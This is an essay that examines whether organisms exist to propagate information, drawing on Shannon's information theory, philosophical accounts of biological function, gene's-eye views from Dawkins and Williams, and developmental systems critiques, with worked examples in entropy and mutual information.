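# Does Life Exist to Propagate Information? Purpose, Function and Shannon's Theory

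## What Shannon's theory measures, and what a purpose would add

Some scientists and popular writers claim that living things exist in order to preserve, pass on or create information. "Information" here usually comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories founded in 1948 to work out how well telegraphs, telephones and radios can transmit messages. Biologists have borrowed its vocabulary since the 1950s, and now routinely describe DNA as a code and hormones as signals. "Exist in order to" comes from the much older tradition of teleology, which explains a thing by what it is for. Aristotle thought that a developing animal has its goal within it, and biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood. Whether the mathematics of information can supply a purpose, or only describe things that get their purpose from elsewhere,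 depends on what its quantities measure.

### The engineer's problem

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) addresses the problem of reproducing at one place, exactly or approximately, a message selected at another, when the wire or radio band between them corrupts part of the signal. The engineer cannot know beforehand which message a customer will send, so the equipment has to work for every message in the set. Shannon granted that messages often refer to things in the world, but held that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, the mathematician Weaver concluded that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

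In Shannon's model, an information source produces a message, which a transmitter turns into a signal. A channel carries the signal, noise disturbs it, and a receiver reconstructs the message for a destination, which Shannon describes as "the person (or thing) for whom the message is intended." The word "intended" implies a purpose, but nothing in the equations corresponds to it.

What the equations do contain is a set of possible states and a probability for each. Shannon's measure of how uncertain the state of a variable X is, its entropy, is

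H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible states x and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a teletype machine that prints any of 32 symbols with equal probability has five bits per symbol. One of Shannon's examples shows what the number is good for. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which gives an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. An engineer who spends two binary digits on every letter wastes some of them. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses short strings for common letters and averages exactly 1.75 digits, and no code can do better over long messages. Entropy, then, is the price of a faithful record in the most economical code.

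A channel needs a measure that involves two variables. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Let X be whether a dark cloud hangs over a town at noon and Y whether rain falls there in the afternoon, with these joint probabilities:

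| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Dark cloud | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No dark cloud | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If rain falls on half of all days, the uncertainty about whether it will rain is one bit. A dark cloud at noon raises the chance of rain to 0.8, and a clear sky at noon lowers it to 0.2. Either way, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so looking at the sky supplies about 0.28 bits about the rain. The rain also supplies about 0.28 bits about the cloud, because for someone who was indoors at noon and got wet at four, uncertainty about the cloud falls from 1 bit to about 0.72.

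The two reductions would agree even if the table were not symmetrical. For example, if rain never falls without a cloud, the four entries, read along the rows, might be 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.5. Seeing the sky at noon then cuts the uncertainty about rain from 0.722 bits to 0.485, while learning whether it rains cuts the uncertainty about the sky from 1 bit to 0.764. Both reductions are about 0.24 bits. They are always equal because the formula is equivalent to H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair, and swapping X and Y does not change its value.

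Shannon uses the same quantity to treat noise. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and flips one digit in a hundred at random. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.081 bits per digit. The rate of transmission is therefore 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 that subtracting the errors would give. If the channel flips half the digits at random, half still arrive correct, but the rate is zero because the receiver would do as well by tossing a coin. If it flips every digit, the rate is the full 1,000 bits a second, because the receiver can flip them all back.

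The most famous result concerns a channel's capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of source probabilities can achieve across it. Shannon proved that codes can make errors as rare as the engineer likes at any rate below capacity, but not at rates above it. The theorem is about what a designer can achieve, and the wish to have the message reproduced comes from the designer.

### Source, channel, receiver and noise

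In Shannon's mathematics, the source, channel and destination are probability distributions taken from a single table, though their names suggest pieces of equipment. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) describes the convention in which the source is P(X), the channel is P(Y|X) and the destination is P(Y). In the weather table, this makes the cloud the source and the rain the destination. The mathematics equally allows P(Y) as the source and P(X|Y) as the channel, which makes the rain the source and the cloud the destination.

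Noise has the same status. Shannon writes the received signal as a function of the transmitted signal and the noise, and treats both as chance variables. One of them counts as the noise because the receiver is trying to recover the other. The hum of the mains is noise to two people on the telephone, but an engineer testing the line for interference is trying to recover the hum, and the conversation gets in the way. Philosophers of biology have used this freedom to argue that genes and environment can trade places as source and background.

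The amount of information also depends on which states one chooses to distinguish. *What is Shannon information?* (Lombardi, Holik and Vanni, 2015) gives the example of a roulette wheel. A gambler who bets on single numbers faces a source with 37 states, and one who bets on colours faces a source with three. If every pocket is equally likely, the same wheel produces about 5.2 bits per spin for the first gambler and about 1.15 for the second. Even successful communication is partly a matter of convention, because any fixed one-to-one matching between the states at the two ends will do, as with the channel that flips every digit.

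Shannon's theory is not circular, though critics of informational purposes sometimes conclude that it is. Defining the entropy of a variable requires only a set of states and their probabilities, not a channel or a receiver. Lombardi and colleagues also argue that a quantity can be relative without being subjective. A train's velocity is relative to a frame of reference, but once the frame is fixed, the velocity is a plain fact. Information is relative to the whole communication arrangement in the same way. The critics are still right about a narrower point. Just as physics has no one real frame for measuring velocity, information theory has no quantity that picks out one variable as the one for whose sake the others exist. A biologist who says that the organism is the channel and the next generation is the receiver has chosen a frame, perhaps a useful one.

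### What meaning has that correlation lacks

The cloud and the rain share correlational information, which requires only statistical dependence. Many philosophers think that biologists often mean something richer, semantic information, which is about something and can be false or go unfulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) illustrates the difference with the alarm call that vervet monkeys give when a snake approaches. The call is about the snake, but not the other way around. It can also be wrong, since a monkey may call when no snake is there. Many of a monkey's traits are not about anything, and the call is about snakes, not about every circumstance that happens to go along with them.

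Mutual information has none of these features. It is symmetric, so it has no direction. It does not allow for error, because a dark cloud on a dry day is simply one of the cases that make up the 0.1 in the table. It is not restricted to particular sources, because anything with alternative states counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007), an earlier entry by different writers, gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about past climate. Scientists read the rings, but the tree does not use them to control its growth or flowering.

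Several theorists have tried to explain what Shannon's theory leaves out using only statistics and causation. Direction is the easiest feature to explain this way. During pregnancy, a mammal's pituitary gland raises the level of the hormone prolactin, and the mammary glands respond by preparing to make milk. Prolactin and milk flow carry equal correlational information about each other, but the hormone travels from the pituitary to the breast. This physical process supplies the direction that the probabilities lack, without any need for a purpose.

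Error is much harder to account for. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures the content of a signal by how far it shifts the probability of each state of the world. If four states are equally likely and a sender gives a signal only in states 1 and 3, the signal doubles the probability of each, a gain of one bit, and rules out the other two. If the sender sometimes misfires and gives the signal in state 2, the signal no longer rules out state 2, so sending it in that state doesn't make it false. One repair, proposed by Jonathan Birch, is to define a signal's content as the information it would carry in the nearest stable arrangement where every state has a signal of its own. This allows for error, but it does so by comparing the actual signals with that arrangement, which is a standard from outside the actual statistics.

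*A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* explicitly adds such a standard. Shannon's channel records how people use a label such as "rain." The paper adds a second, semantic channel made of truth functions, which give the degree to which the label is true of each state. Shannon's probabilities alone do not include these degrees of truth. If a modeller fits them to actual usage, as the method allows, habitual misuse of a label will become part of its truth conditions, and Skyrms's difficulty will return.

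Biological function looks more promising as a source of standards, because it already has the features in question. A trait can fail to do what it is supposed to do. Blinking has the function of spreading tears across the eye, but spreading tears does not have the function of blinking. Only some effects of some things are functions. Function is not enough for meaning, since hearts have a function but are not about anything. It is, however, the starting point for teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain what a signal means by the functions of the systems that make or use it.

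### What "exists to" can mean

The claim that hearts exist to pump blood can mean three things. One is that pumping is an effect of hearts. This is true but doesn't explain why there are hearts, and in the same sense hearts exist to make a thumping sound and noses exist to hold up glasses. A stronger claim is that pumping is the heart's selected function, the effect that explains why natural selection kept hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the sound did not contribute to this. The third is that someone intends hearts to pump blood, as engineers intend a pacemaker to keep a heartbeat regular.

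Shannon's equipment has a purpose in the sense that someone assigned it one, and so does any system to which a scientist assigns a goal. In some models, information counts as meaningful if it helps a system reach a target the modeller has set, such as a trader's profit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) argue in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigns the goal, not for the system itself. Unless it appeals to a creator, a claim about what life is for has to rest on something in the organisms or their history.

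The modern form of the selected-function view descends from a 1973 article by the philosopher Larry Wright, which *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith 1993) credits with decisively reorienting the debate. On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping is therefore a function of the heart, but thumping is not, since the heart isn't there because it thumps. Critics such as Christopher Boorse objected that the analysis covers too much. For example, a leak in a gas hose may persist because it knocks out anyone who comes to mend it, but nobody would call that the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by requiring that the "because" refer to a history of natural selection.

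Defining function by selection history also allows for malfunction. A malformed heart belongs to a lineage in which hearts were selected for pumping, so pumping is still its function. Millikan stresses in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a device produced under abnormal conditions may have a function it cannot perform.

The drawback of this account is that a trait's function depends on its past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) records the objection that William Harvey understood what the heart does some two and a half centuries before Darwin published. Millikan replies that "function" is now a theoretical term of evolutionary biology, so what Harvey had in mind does not settle its definition. Functions also change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they gave warmth, and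 later because they allowed flight, and it is not obvious when each became the function. For extinct animals, the record of selection is mostly unavailable.

In 1975 Robert Cummins rejected earlier writers' assumption that a functional statement explains why a part is there, complaining that such assumptions had never been systematically defended. On his view, here called the contribution view, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and its valves and chambers contribute to the pumping. The analysis does not depend on a part's history, and it works equally well for the pistons of a car. It also works for the parts of a process that leads to disease or death, so having a function in this sense does not imply benefit. The analysis has no place for malfunction, because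 a heart that cannot pump lacks that function. Many philosophers accept both notions and use selection to explain why a trait exists and contribution to explain how an organism works. The contribution view is the more permissive guide to purpose, since an investigator who picks a different capacity to explain will find different functions.

In 1958, well before this dispute, Colin Pittendrigh suggested that biologists call end-directed systems "teleonomic," a proposal that Hennig (2011) notes he made only in passing. Biologists could then say that a turtle comes ashore to lay its eggs without committing themselves to "Aristotelian teleology as an efficient causal principle," the idea that a future goal somehow pulls the turtle up the beach. Pittendrigh drew on cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, in which a thermostat or a warm-blooded animal counts as goal-directed because it corrects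 departures from a set temperature. Jacques Monod and others later used feedback mechanisms to explain goal-directed behaviour, and natural selection to explain why organisms have those mechanisms. The word "teleonomic" explains neither the behaviour nor the mechanisms, and it describes behaviour as end-directed without specifying the end.

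## The claim that organisms exist to propagate genetic information

The best-known version of the claim is older than genetics. "A hen is only an egg's way of making another egg" comes from *Life and Habit* (1878) by the English novelist Samuel Butler, although, according to Today in Science History's *Hen Quotes*, Butler presented it as an existing saying. The book argues that heredity is unconscious memory. An egg grows into a hen because it is continuous with the eggs its parents hatched from and, in some sense, remembers what to do. On this view, hen and egg are stages of one continuing creature. Butler joked that perhaps people say the hen lays the egg because the egg "does not cackle when it has laid the hen," and he found no good reason to treat either as the means to the other.

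### Vehicles, packages and encyclopedias

The modern claim owes most to Richard Dawkins, the Oxford zoologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins distinguishes replicators, in practice genes, which leave copies of themselves, from vehicles, usually organisms, which carry the replicators and interact with the environment. The review *Selfish genetic elements* explains that genes come first because an organism lasts only one generation, and only genes pass faithfully from parent to offspring.

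In *God's Utility Function*, Dawkins (1995) asks what living things maximise, which an economist would call their utility function. He uses reverse engineering, which means working out what problem an unfamiliar object would be good at solving. For example, an archaeologist could reject the idea that a slide rule was a butter knife because its scales are too precise. A cheetah's teeth, claws and leg muscles suggest an engineer who wanted dead gazelles, while a gazelle's body suggests one who wanted live gazelles and starving cheetahs. Dawkins argues that the survival of the DNA that builds each body explains both animals. It also explains behaviour that no plan for the good of the species would include, such as male wrens endangering themselves by singing.

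The Divine Engineer in this argument is a teaching device. Dawkins puts quotation marks around the "purpose" of the cheetah, calls the apparent design of living things an illusion, and concludes that the universe looks as it should if it has "no design, no purpose." The magazine nevertheless introduced the article with the line that life "has no higher purpose than to perpetuate the survival of DNA," which implies that DNA survival is life's purpose, though a low one. Dawkins is partly to blame for this reading. In *River Out of Eden*, the book from which the article comes, he writes that life is "just bytes and bytes and bytes of digital information" (quoted in NetFuture, 2012), and he means this literally, unlike his talk of purpose.

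The American evolutionary biologist George Williams thought that Dawkins had not gone far enough. In *A Package of Information*, Williams (1996) complains that Dawkins still treated the gene as an object, when it is the pattern of bases that a DNA molecule carries. *Don Quixote* is the same book on paper, on a disc or read aloud. Coffee cups break, but the instructions for making them survive, so new ones appear, and Williams says the same of hands and noses. Information has no mass or length, and gold cannot be measured in bytes, so biologists work with two domains that share no units. In a 1992 book Williams named the informational one the "codical domain," after *codex*. He wanted to clarify a dispute about whether selection acts on genes, individuals or groups. He held that a gene should be compared with a genotype, which is also information, and not with a body. His thesis is about what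 lasts and evolves, and it assigns no purpose to organisms.

Christoph Adami, a physicist at Michigan State University, comes closest to saying that life is information. In Quanta Magazine's *The Information Theory of Life* (2015), Adami defines information as the ability to predict better than chance, calls DNA "an encyclopedia about the world we live in," and describes evolution as moving information from the environment into the genome. In Preposterous Universe's *Christoph Adami on How Information Makes Sense of Biology*, Adami proposes replacing "evolution" with "information" in the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's maxim that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Bridging the Gaps' *Evolution of Biological Information* quotes a slogan from Adami's book, "Life is information that maintains itself." PBS's *What is life?* offers a similar formula, about information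 that copies itself, but calls it glib. Both formulas define life without saying what it is for. Adami explains that organisms hold information because those that predict well survive at a higher rate, so the information exists for the sake of survival rather than the reverse.

### From copying to purpose, step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole route from copying to purpose. With the gaps filled in, it would run roughly like this:

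1. Genes whose effects lead to more copies of them become more common.
2. So the genes that are common today are mostly ones whose effects helped them to spread.
3. So the parts of organisms have functions, namely the effects that helped the genes behind them to spread.
4. So the whole organism has a function, which is to spread its genes.
5. So organisms exist in order to make copies of genetic information.

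The opening premise, that gene variants which leave more copies become more common, is close to arithmetic. If a variant leaves 1% more copies per generation than its rival, in a population large enough for chance not to matter, it will grow from one copy in a thousand to half of the total in about 700 generations. The same calculation would work equally well for chain letters, and it doesn't involve a goal.

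It is also true that today's common genes mostly helped their own spread, with two qualifications. Chance can make a gene common, especially in small populations, and a gene spreads by leaving more copies than its rivals, which need not be as many as possible. Dawkins's example of forest trees shows the second point. If every tree were short, each would get the same sunlight with far less wood, but a slightly taller variant would then spread, and the competition ends with all the trees wastefully tall. They could presumably have put the wasted material into seeds. So Dawkins's claim that the living world maximises DNA survival has to mean that a successful gene outdoes its competitors, even though the forest as a whole may well produce less DNA than it could.

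Biologists ordinarily infer the functions of an organism's parts from their selection history, which gives each part a particular function, such as pumping for hearts. Copying helps explain why selection kept the pumping, but pumping is still the heart's function. The effects that spread a gene also need not help the organism that carries it. For example, a gene that causes more than half of an animal's sperm to carry it can spread even while it makes the animal less fertile.

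Explanations by selection are comparative, so they explain the features of organisms but not why those organisms exist. Hens that laid more viable eggs outbred hens that laid fewer, which explains why today's hens are good layers. It does not explain why there are hens at all, because the competition was only among hens. Larry Wright's looser formula might seem to rescue the claim, since any hen is there because its ancestors reproduced. But that formula also gives the gas leak a function, and the requirement that excludes the leak, a history of selection among rivals, excludes whole hens too. Calling reproduction itself a selected function is also uninformative, because an effect counts as a selected function by having contributed to reproduction.

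The claim is easier to defend if the body is treated as something that genes produce. If, early in the history of life, genes that built bodies left more copies than genes that did not, then bodies do have a history of selection against rivals, and they exist because they carry genes. Dawkins (2015) suggests a similar view in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, where "everything extends from replicators" and an organism is the set of products whose genes share one route into the future. This seems to be the best case for step 4. However, it gives a function to having a body in general, and applies to the hen only as a late example of an organism with a body.

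The claim also assumes that an organism's genes share a common fate, which they do not always do. The biologist David Haig studies conflicts within a single genome, and *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* gives a standard example. In a young animal, selection favours gene copies inherited from the father that draw more food from the mother than the copies inherited from her do. The animal cannot be built in the way that best spreads both, so saying that it exists to spread its genes does not specify which genes.

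The claim that organisms exist to propagate genetic information takes a fact about their ancestors, that they passed on their genes, and turns it into an aim. A mule's heart has the function of pumping blood, but mules are almost always sterile, and selection has never maintained a lineage of them. If organisms exist to pass on genes, a sterile mule has either failed or exists for nothing, and neither conclusion adds anything to the biology of mules.

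### Copies and bits

Step 5 also introduces the word "information," which was unnecessary in the earlier steps. The argument is about copies, which are not the same as information in Shannon's sense.

DNA has four bases. If each position in a stretch of 100 is equally likely to hold any of them, there are 4^100 possible sequences, and the entropy is log2(4^100) = 200 bits. Suppose that a cell now makes a million exact copies. The entropy of the whole collection is that of the original plus whatever uncertainty about the copies remains for someone who knows the original:

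H(original, copies) = H(original) + H(copies | original) = 200 + 0 = 200 bits.

A million copies of a genetic sequence protect it against loss, because any one of them is enough to recover it if the rest perish. But together they have the same entropy as one copy.

Inaccurate copying gives a much higher total. If each base has a 1% chance of being miscopied as one of the other three, each copy adds about 9.7 bits, and a million copies of the one original bring the total to about 9.7 million bits. The mutual information between the original and any single copy falls from 200 bits to about 190. Entropy is greatest when every sequence is equally likely, before selection has sorted the useful ones from the rest. Selection favours sequences for what they do rather than for randomness as such, so it usually lowers entropy.

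If organisms existed to pass on as much mutual information as possible to the next generation, they would do well to pad their genomes with random bases and copy them accurately, even though this would use energy and produce no more offspring. Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall have argued that DNA is built for transmission, but their claim is about the molecule, not the purpose of organisms.

Adami would not accept entropy as the measure, arguing in *What is information?* (2016) that it is distinct from information and that writers often confuse the two. On Adami's account a genome holds information only about an environment, so a random sequence has high entropy and next to no information. This correlational information can also vary independently of copying. When the environment changes abruptly, as in Adami's example of the dinosaurs' extinction, sequences that were informative about it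 no longer are, although they are unchanged and the cells go on copying them.

Selection can increase information in this sense. Stegmann's *Evolution and information* describes a computer simulation that Schneider published in 2000. Nucleic acids with random sequences mutated and underwent selection for sites that proteins bind efficiently, and after about 700 generations the sequences at those sites had become predictable. Recording a position that could hold any base takes two bits, while recording one that always holds an A takes none, so the drop measures the information the site has gained. The simulation is a counterexample to the creationist claim that mutation and selection cannot add information. But it selected for binding, and information increased because binding needs particular sequences.

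### A way of predicting adaptations

Defenders of the gene's-eye view can reply that most of these objections don't apply to them, because they never proposed a purpose for life. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis, in a comment printed with Dawkins (1996), *A Survival Machine*, reports spending a lot of time arguing with people who have "overinterpreted" selfish genes. *The two languages of science* makes the same point about Dawkins's sentence calling human beings "robot vehicles" for their genes. Dawkins knew that a molecule cannot be selfish, and used the image to convey the central role of genes in evolution.

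The claim can still serve as a method, which philosophers call agential thinking. The biologist asks what a trait would be for if some agent had designed it to reach a goal, and uses the answer to predict what selection will have produced. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks whether such statements about goals are literally true, reflect a human bias that science should get rid of, or serve as a useful heuristic. Evolutionary biologists routinely treat an animal's traits as means to its survival and reproduction. They can equally treat a gene as the agent, and may then attribute a different goal to the same animal.

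Food conflicts in young mammals show why it can be useful to treat genes as agents. Suppose a mother's later young will have a different father, and extra milk now would add one to a juvenile's expected number of offspring but reduce its half-siblings' total by three. A gene copy from the mother has a one-in-two chance of being in each half-sibling, so a copy that led the juvenile to take the milk would gain 1 and lose 1.5. A copy from the father is not in the half-siblings by descent, so it would gain 1 and lose nothing. Selection therefore favours taking the milk when the gene came from the father and leaving it when the gene came from the mother. "The father's genes want more milk" is a short way of stating this result, and a biologist who considered only the good of the animal would have no reason to look for it.

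Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, review how such cases brought behavioural ecologists, who have long talked this way, into conflict with population geneticists, who mostly have not. They recommend combining the two approaches, and value agential thinking for its creative potential. That seems sensible, provided that a calculation like the one above backs the metaphor. The gene's-eye view then has no bearing on whether organisms have a purpose. Physicists likewise predict the path of a light ray by supposing that it takes the quickest route, without concluding that light has a purpose.

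### Is information a separate domain?

Williams's codical domain is harder to defend as a manner of speaking, because Williams said that it was real. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Information in Biology*, reads Williams as making information a basic ingredient of the universe, alongside mass and energy, and objects that this creates a puzzle about how the codical and material domains affect each other. Williams thought the puzzle important, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it comes only from an "unnecessary reification," the mistake of treating a property as a kind of stuff. Different DNA molecules can share a sequence over millions of years, as different keys can share a shape, without a second domain. Williams came close to agreeing. Magne (2016), in *G. C. Williams and clarifications about information*, quotes Williams's 1992 statement that "Information can exist only as a material pattern." If so,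 information's lack of physical units such as weight is weak evidence for a separate domain, since a tune also has no weight, though every performance of it is moving air.

The philosopher John Wilkins makes a broader criticism in *Information is the new Aristotelianism (and Dawkins is a hylomorphist)* (2014), published on the blog Evolving Thoughts. Aristotle's doctrine of hylomorphism explained a thing by its matter and its form, as a pot is clay in a certain shape. Chemists gave up form as a separate principle when they learned to explain substances by the arrangement of their atoms. Wilkins thinks that biologists have brought it back under the name of information. He criticizes a passage about willow seeds drifting past a window, in which Dawkins writes that it is "raining instructions" outside and adds, "That is not a metaphor, it is the plain truth."

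Wilkins objects that A, C, G and T are names for molecules, and that names leave things out. For example, cells attach a small chemical group to some of the Cs, which changes how they use the gene, but the four-letter spelling does not show it. NetFuture, another critic of the digital picture, points out that changing one base can alter how easily the DNA bends or the temperature at which its strands separate, and either change can affect gene activity whatever the altered triplet codes for. In Evolving Thoughts' *Why not information?* (2008), Wilkins argues more generally that abstractions cause nothing. When someone presses a computer key, a circuit closes and the movement of electrons causes what follows. Wilkins thinks biology can drop formal causes just as it dropped final causes, Aristotle's term for purposes. Evolving Thoughts' *Genes* (2014) keeps one use of the word "information",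 for the matching of a DNA sequence to an RNA sequence and then to a protein, though Wilkins thinks "structure" would do as well.

A commenter on the 2008 post objected that the same reasoning would show that a hard drive holds no information. Another replied that people build computers so that their operations can be read as information processing, whereas nobody built cells. The reply is fair, but it makes the literal use of "information" depend on a designer's purpose, which the claim about organisms was supposed to do without. Wilkins seems right that no free-floating information pushes molecules around, but that doesn't mean patterns explain nothing. A brass key and a steel key open the same lock because they have the same shape, and a description of the metals alone would leave that out.

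### From function to value

Some people go further and treat information as the source of value. In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes a rising creed he calls Dataism, which holds that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's value lies in its contribution to processing them. By this standard, humans rank above chickens only because they absorb more data and process it with better algorithms, and a system that did both better would rank above humans. Harari ends the book by asking whether life really is just data processing.

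Even if organisms had the selected function of spreading genetic information, that would not give anyone a reason to help them do it. A selected function explains how something came to be there, whereas a reason has to count in favour of doing something. Dawkins describes a wasp that paralyses a caterpillar without killing it, so that the larva will have fresh meat. The sting has a clear function, but that function gives nobody a reason to bring the wasp a caterpillar. Dawkins also explains ageing as a result of selection, which favoured vigour in the reproductive years and did little to preserve it later, but this explanation gives nobody a reason to stop looking after their elderly parents.

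Even when an organ's evolved function matches our reason for preserving it, the reason doesn't come from the function. Cardiologists repair hearts because their patients want to live. If we discovered that selection had kept hearts for the sound they make, patients would need them to pump blood just as much.

A defender could answer with an Aristotelian argument from the philosopher Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001). Foot argued that living things have standards of their own, so that an oak with feeble roots is a defective oak, and that judgements of human virtue and vice are of the same type. If she is right, some facts about what an organism is like bear on how it should live. But her standard is the characteristic life of the species, and she expressly separated this from function in the evolutionary biologist's sense. Her standard would support courage and friendship even if they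 do nothing to propagate DNA.

The defender might instead add the premise that information is good in itself. This has some appeal, because when a species dies out, a record that took millions of years to accumulate goes with it, and many people feel that as a loss apart from any use the species had. But the premise needs a measure of information, and the obvious ones give strange results. A random sequence would rank above a working gene of the same length if the measure were entropy, and a vat of bacteria would rank above the last pair of rhinoceroses if it were the number of copies. A defender who replies that only information useful to living things should count has brought in the interests of those living things, and it is then hard to see what value the information adds.

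## Whether genes or the environment count as the source

The claim that organisms exist to pass on genetic information treats genes as the message and the rest of the organism as the channel that carries it. Both terms come from Shannon's model, and since the early 1990s a number of philosophers have argued that the model does not support this use of them. They belong to developmental systems theory, which Stegmann (2012), in *Varieties of Parity*, describes as a fairly loose set of views. Its central theme is that organisms inherit far more than DNA. An egg cell also supplies membranes, chemical gradients and working machinery, and many parents supply nests, habits or useful microbes. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray applied this theme to information in a 1994 article. Griffiths (2001), in *Genetic Information*, calls the resulting position the parity thesis, which holds that any defensible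 notion of developmental information applies to non-genetic causes of development as well as to genes.

### The test card

Griffiths begins by granting that genes carry information. The genes can be treated as the source, the organism's life cycle as the signal, and everything else that development needs, such as food and warmth, as the channel. If these conditions stay the same, differences between life cycles reveal differences between genes. But an observer can equally hold the genes constant and let the food vary, in which case differences between life cycles reveal differences in food.

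Television engineers used to make this switch routinely. For a viewer, the broadcast is the source, and the aerial, the weather and the set are channel conditions. To check a set, an engineer tuned it to the test card, a fixed pattern that the station transmitted for this purpose. Because the pattern did not vary, any distortion on the screen came from the equipment or the air, which had now become the source. Griffiths concludes that a source is whichever channel condition an observer is using the signal to investigate.

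Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, a textbook on the philosophy of biology, use a doorbell to make the same point. Whether it rings depends on the button, the battery and the wiring. People treat the button as the source and the rest as the channel, but this distinction is "a fact about our interests, not a fact about the physical world." That is true of the labels, but once they are assigned, the amounts of information are matters of fact, just as a train's velocity is once a reference frame is chosen. People single out the button because the householder installed the bell to announce callers, a purpose that the probabilities don't represent.

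Biologists also treat either genes or the environment as the source, depending on which they hold constant. A geneticist looking for mutants may raise monkeys under identical conditions, so that any differences between them point to genes. A researcher studying maternal care may instead use cloned monkeys raised by different mothers. Botanists plant genetically identical plants across a landscape and use their growth to measure how the soil or climate varies. Natural selection has produced something similar in certain aphids, whose genetically identical offspring develop into soldiers under some conditions and not under others. Sterelny and Griffiths describe this as a constant genetic channel that transmits information about non-genetic factors to the next generation. If the language of channels implied that a body exists to transmit its genes, it would also imply that an aphid's genes exist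 to transmit information about its surroundings.

### Two coins and a trait

A small example shows how much the amounts depend on what varies. Suppose that a gene G comes in two versions and an environment E in two states, and that a fair coin settles each. A trait appears only when the two coins differ:

| G | E | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Absent |
| Heads | Tails | Present |
| Tails | Heads | Present |
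| Tails | Tails | Absent |

Half of all individuals have the trait, so the uncertainty about it is one bit. Learning whether G is heads or tails leaves the chance of the trait at one half, because E is still a fair coin. G alone therefore carries 0 bits about the trait, and so does E alone. Knowing both coins determines the trait, so G and E together carry the full bit.

If a laboratory raises every animal in the same conditions, E is fixed, say at heads. The trait then appears exactly when G is tails, so G carries 1 bit about the trait. If a breeder uses clones, G is fixed instead, and E carries 1 bit. The same mechanism connects genes, environment and trait in all three cases.

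In an intermediate case, G remains a fair coin but E comes up heads in 90% of individuals. G then carries about 0.53 bits about the trait. E still carries none, because an individual in either environment has an even chance of the trait. If instead E is the fair coin and 90% of individuals share one version of the gene, E carries about 0.53 bits and G carries none. The nearly constant factor carries no information, although it is as much a cause of the trait as before. So a scientist who reports that genes carry most of the information about a trait is describing how genes and environments vary in a particular population, as well as how the trait develops.

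The example also shows that dividing the information between the two causes can't settle the matter. When both coins are fair, the whole bit depends on their combination, and neither coin alone provides any of it.

### Limbs, diets and nests

Real cases are less extreme but have the same structure. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who defended the special status of genetic information, accepted that both genes and the environment carry information in the sense of correlation. An individual with the gene for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, will have short arms and legs, so the gene carries information about adult form. A malnourished baby will be underweight, so the baby's environment carries information about growth in the same sense. Maynard Smith therefore based the distinction on natural selection instead, though Griffiths replies that selection has shaped many non-genetic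 causes too.

In phenylketonuria, either the gene or the diet can count as the source of information. People with the mutation cannot process phenylalanine, a component of most proteins, and on an ordinary diet it builds up and damages the brain. Sterelny and Griffiths note that when everyone eats an ordinary diet, the mutation accounts for all of the difference between people who have the resulting disability and people who do not. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents the damage. Among children who all have the mutation, the diet therefore carries the information about which of them will be disabled. If every child with the mutation receives the low-phenylalanine diet, the mutation carries almost no information about who will be disabled.

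Crocodile eggs develop as males at intermediate nest temperatures and as females at higher or lower ones. If half the eggs in a population are in the intermediate range, nest temperature carries one bit of information about sex. Crocodiles have no sex chromosomes, so their genes carry almost no information about it. In humans, the sex chromosomes carry nearly one bit.

Griffiths uses the crocodile to bring out an assumption about genes. Nobody thinks that warm, rotting vegetation has any connection with maleness outside the nest, but people who talk of a "gay gene" imagine an instruction to be gay that persists even in a straight carrier. They treat the gene as aimed at its effect whether or not the effect occurs, which makes genetic influences seem harder to alter than they are. A correlation cannot have such an aim, because if the effect does not occur, the correlation is weaker.

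The same assumption appears in talk of a genetic program. Some evolutionary psychologists say that the human genome contains instructions to develop differently in different circumstances. No one says that it contains an instruction to grow rudimentary limbs on exposure to thalidomide, the drug that caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. In the correlational sense, that outcome is no different from any other, since the same genes yield different limbs in different chemical surroundings. Leaving it out of the program requires a distinction between intended and unintended outcomes, which Shannon's theory does not include.

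### What the reversal establishes

The argument shows that the mathematics does not identify genes as the message. If information means statistical dependence, any factor whose variation makes a difference to development can be a source. The conclusion that genes are the message and the organism merely their transmitter therefore needs support from outside the theory. Bergstrom and Rosvall (2008), in *The transmission sense of information*, look for that support in natural selection, which they think has adapted DNA to carry information between generations.

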